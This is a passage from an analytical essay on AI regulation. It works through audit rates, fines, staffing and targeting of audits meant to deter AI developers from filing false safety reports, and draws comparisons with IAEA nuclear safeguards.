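The threat of losing customers is an unreliable deterrent, because customers mostly react to harm that reaches them. A bank would have good reason to leave a developer that had lied about leaks of the bank's data. If the developer had instead hidden how much its model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the product would be as useful to the bank as before. Concern for reputation may therefore do least to deter the violations that an inspector most wants to prevent.

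Restricting access to a market can cost a company more than a fine. If a quarter of the example company's sales are in the EU, blocking those sales for a little over six weeks costs it $1.2 billion in revenue. The Commission may hesitate to use this power, though, since European businesses that depend on the model would suffer too.

The IAEA has the same difficulty with its heaviest sanction. It can't fine a state. When its board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. After the board referred North Korea in 1993, the Council called on it to reconsider its withdrawal from the NPT. The Council didn't impose sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. Iran's case moved faster. The board referred it in February 2006, and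 the Council imposed sanctions that December.

A government deciding whether to divert plutonium has to guess how the great powers will react, and its potential loss ranges from a resolution to economic isolation. An AI developer can read the maximum fine in the statute and ask its lawyers what a court is likely to uphold. The fine is the smaller penalty but is easier to predict, so the audit calculation is more useful for the EU than it has been for the IAEA.

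### The people needed for 16 audits

Money is not the main obstacle to auditing, since sixteen level 2 audits at $1 million each would cost $16 million a year and the six developers in the example have a combined turnover of $240 billion. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law.

Specialists are harder to find. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and medical software. They scaled the public staff in each to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. They concluded that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public employees for auditing if AI proves as risky and as concentrated as the most dangerous of these industries. They also expect some audits to need up to a dozen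 people for a single threat.

Stein and colleagues call this a first, simplistic estimate, and note that the size of an industry doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. The industry has also grown, and the company in the example has a larger turnover than the whole industry they started from.

A rough count of the work in the example gives a similar answer. Suppose each audit covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, and each threat occupies 12 specialists for two months. One audit then takes six person-years and 16 take 96, not counting lawyers or managers. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had a little over 100 technical staff, and the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in total. Either body would have to give up most of its other work to carry out the 16 audits.

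Stein and colleagues suggest that public employees carry out the tests that need sensitive information or access to a model's internals, while private firms under public supervision audit governance and security and run standard benchmarks. They also find that more than 70% of the audit staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products itself, are technical specialists. An agency that only supervised private auditors could rely more on generalists.

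Better audits can also reduce the number of staff the agency needs. In the example, nine audits would be enough if they exposed 90% of the false reports they examined instead of 50%, which would save staff as long as each audit took less than about 1.8 times as much work. Better audits would also raise the largest gain that the full fine can deter from $1.2 billion to $10.8 billion, which the agency could not achieve with any number of the weaker audits.

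### Auditing some developers more than others

Suppose the agency can carry out only 12 audits. If it spreads them evenly over the 24 reports, each developer faces a 50% audit rate, which is below the break-even rate of two-thirds, and all six have a reason to lie. The agency would do better to audit four developers at the break-even rate, which takes 11 audits, and not audit the other two.

*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a simple model, where people break a rule only if they expect monitoring to fall below some threshold. An inspector who can commit to a monitoring policy should either monitor just above the threshold or not monitor at all, whichever leads to the smaller loss.

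A drawback of this policy is that the two developers left out of the audits will know it, and in this model they will lie. The agency would have to pick the two whose false reports could do the least harm, perhaps because their models are less capable, and watch for either of them catching up.

Size alone is a poor reason to audit a company more when both the gain and the largest fine are proportional to turnover, because the break-even rate is then the same for a company with sales of $4 billion as for one with $40 billion. Under the flat American fines, the larger company needs more audits because its gain is larger but the maximum fine is the same.

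For decades the IAEA set its inspection effort mainly by the kind of plant and the amount of nuclear material, so states with large civilian industries, such as Japan, Germany and Canada, received many of the inspections. The agency now draws up a state-level approach for each country, based on how that state could obtain material for a weapon and on factors such as its technical abilities, its cooperation and the type of safeguards agreement it has.

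Russia and several other members objected that the agency might favour some states over others or act on political information. The agency answered that it uses only objective factors, which it set out for its members in 2014. This made it easier to defend treating states differently, though a state that distrusted the agency could still dispute how it applied the factors.

An AI agency would meet the same objection. Most of the largest developers are American, so a European body that concentrated on the most capable models would mainly audit American companies. A published formula would help. It could take account of what a model can do, what the developer would gain by hiding a danger, how much access the developer gives and whether anyone has caught it hiding one before.

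Europe is already moving towards treating developers unequally. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and that they can count on "increased trust". If this meant fewer audits for anyone who signed, a developer that planned to lie would have a reason to sign.

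Trust is safer when a developer earns it by giving auditors more access. Suppose a signatory gives auditors enough records to detect 80% of false reports instead of 50%. The break-even audit rate falls from 67% to 42%, so auditors can audit the developer less often without making it more willing to lie. The IAEA makes a similar bargain with states, which must accept the Additional Protocol's wider access before the agency reduces their routine inspections.

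### When a fine doesn't stop the next violation

The calculations so far end when the agency catches a violation. But a developer caught using a misleading test could replace it with another misleading test, and the agency would have to detect that one too. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study this problem in a theoretical model. A regulator commits to a detection technology. The firm decides whether to do something harmful and, after each penalty, whether to pay for a redesign that makes the violation hard to recognise again.

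Because the penalties are limited, the model has three possible outcomes. The firm complies from the start, violates until the regulator recognises the violation, or keeps redesigning. For example, in a simplified version with invented numbers, the violation earns the firm 10 a month, each detection costs it 15 and each redesign costs it 5. The first version is worthwhile if it will last more than a month and a half on average, because it then earns more than the 15 lost when it is detected. A redesign is worthwhile if the new version will last more than two months on average, because it then earns more than the combined cost of 20 for the redesign and the next detection.

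| Average time to detection | What the firm does | Cases for the regulator | Months of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Redesigns every time | 2 a year | 12 a year |
| 3 months | Redesigns every time | 4 a year | 12 a year |
| 1.75 months | Violates once and stops | 1 in total | 1.75 in total |
| 1 month | Never violates | None | None |

Halving the detection time from six months to three doubles the regulator's work but leaves the harm unchanged. Jin and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where, below a threshold, more monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. A legislature that doubled an agency's budget might see twice as many penalties and wrongly conclude that the policy was working.

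AI can help both sides. If AI cut the cost of a redesign from 5 to 1 in the simplified version, the firm in the third row would go back to redesigning, and the regulator would have to detect each version within 1.6 months to stop it. Developers of AI models are better placed than most companies to save this way.

The model covers harmful conduct in general, and it fits some claims better than others. A developer can choose a new test for each model, but it can't easily redesign a statement that it carried out a particular review. A larger penalty would also make redesign less attractive, so redesign is a bigger problem under the smaller American fines than under the European one.

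Jin and colleagues also consider a regulator that uses AI to flag suspicious cases and people to review them. They find that when reviewers are scarce, the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. Suppose AI screens all 200 claims in each of the 24 reports, and five of these 4,800 claims are false. It flags 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, so the agency receives about 244 flags. If its staff can review only 60 of them, chosen at random, each false claim has a 20% chance of exposure. Flagging every false claim would raise this chance to only 25%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would reduce the flags to about 52, few enough to review them all, and the chance of exposure would rise to 80%. The developer in the $40 billion example will lie unless its chance of exposure is at least one in three, so only the system with the 1% false positive rate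 would deter it.
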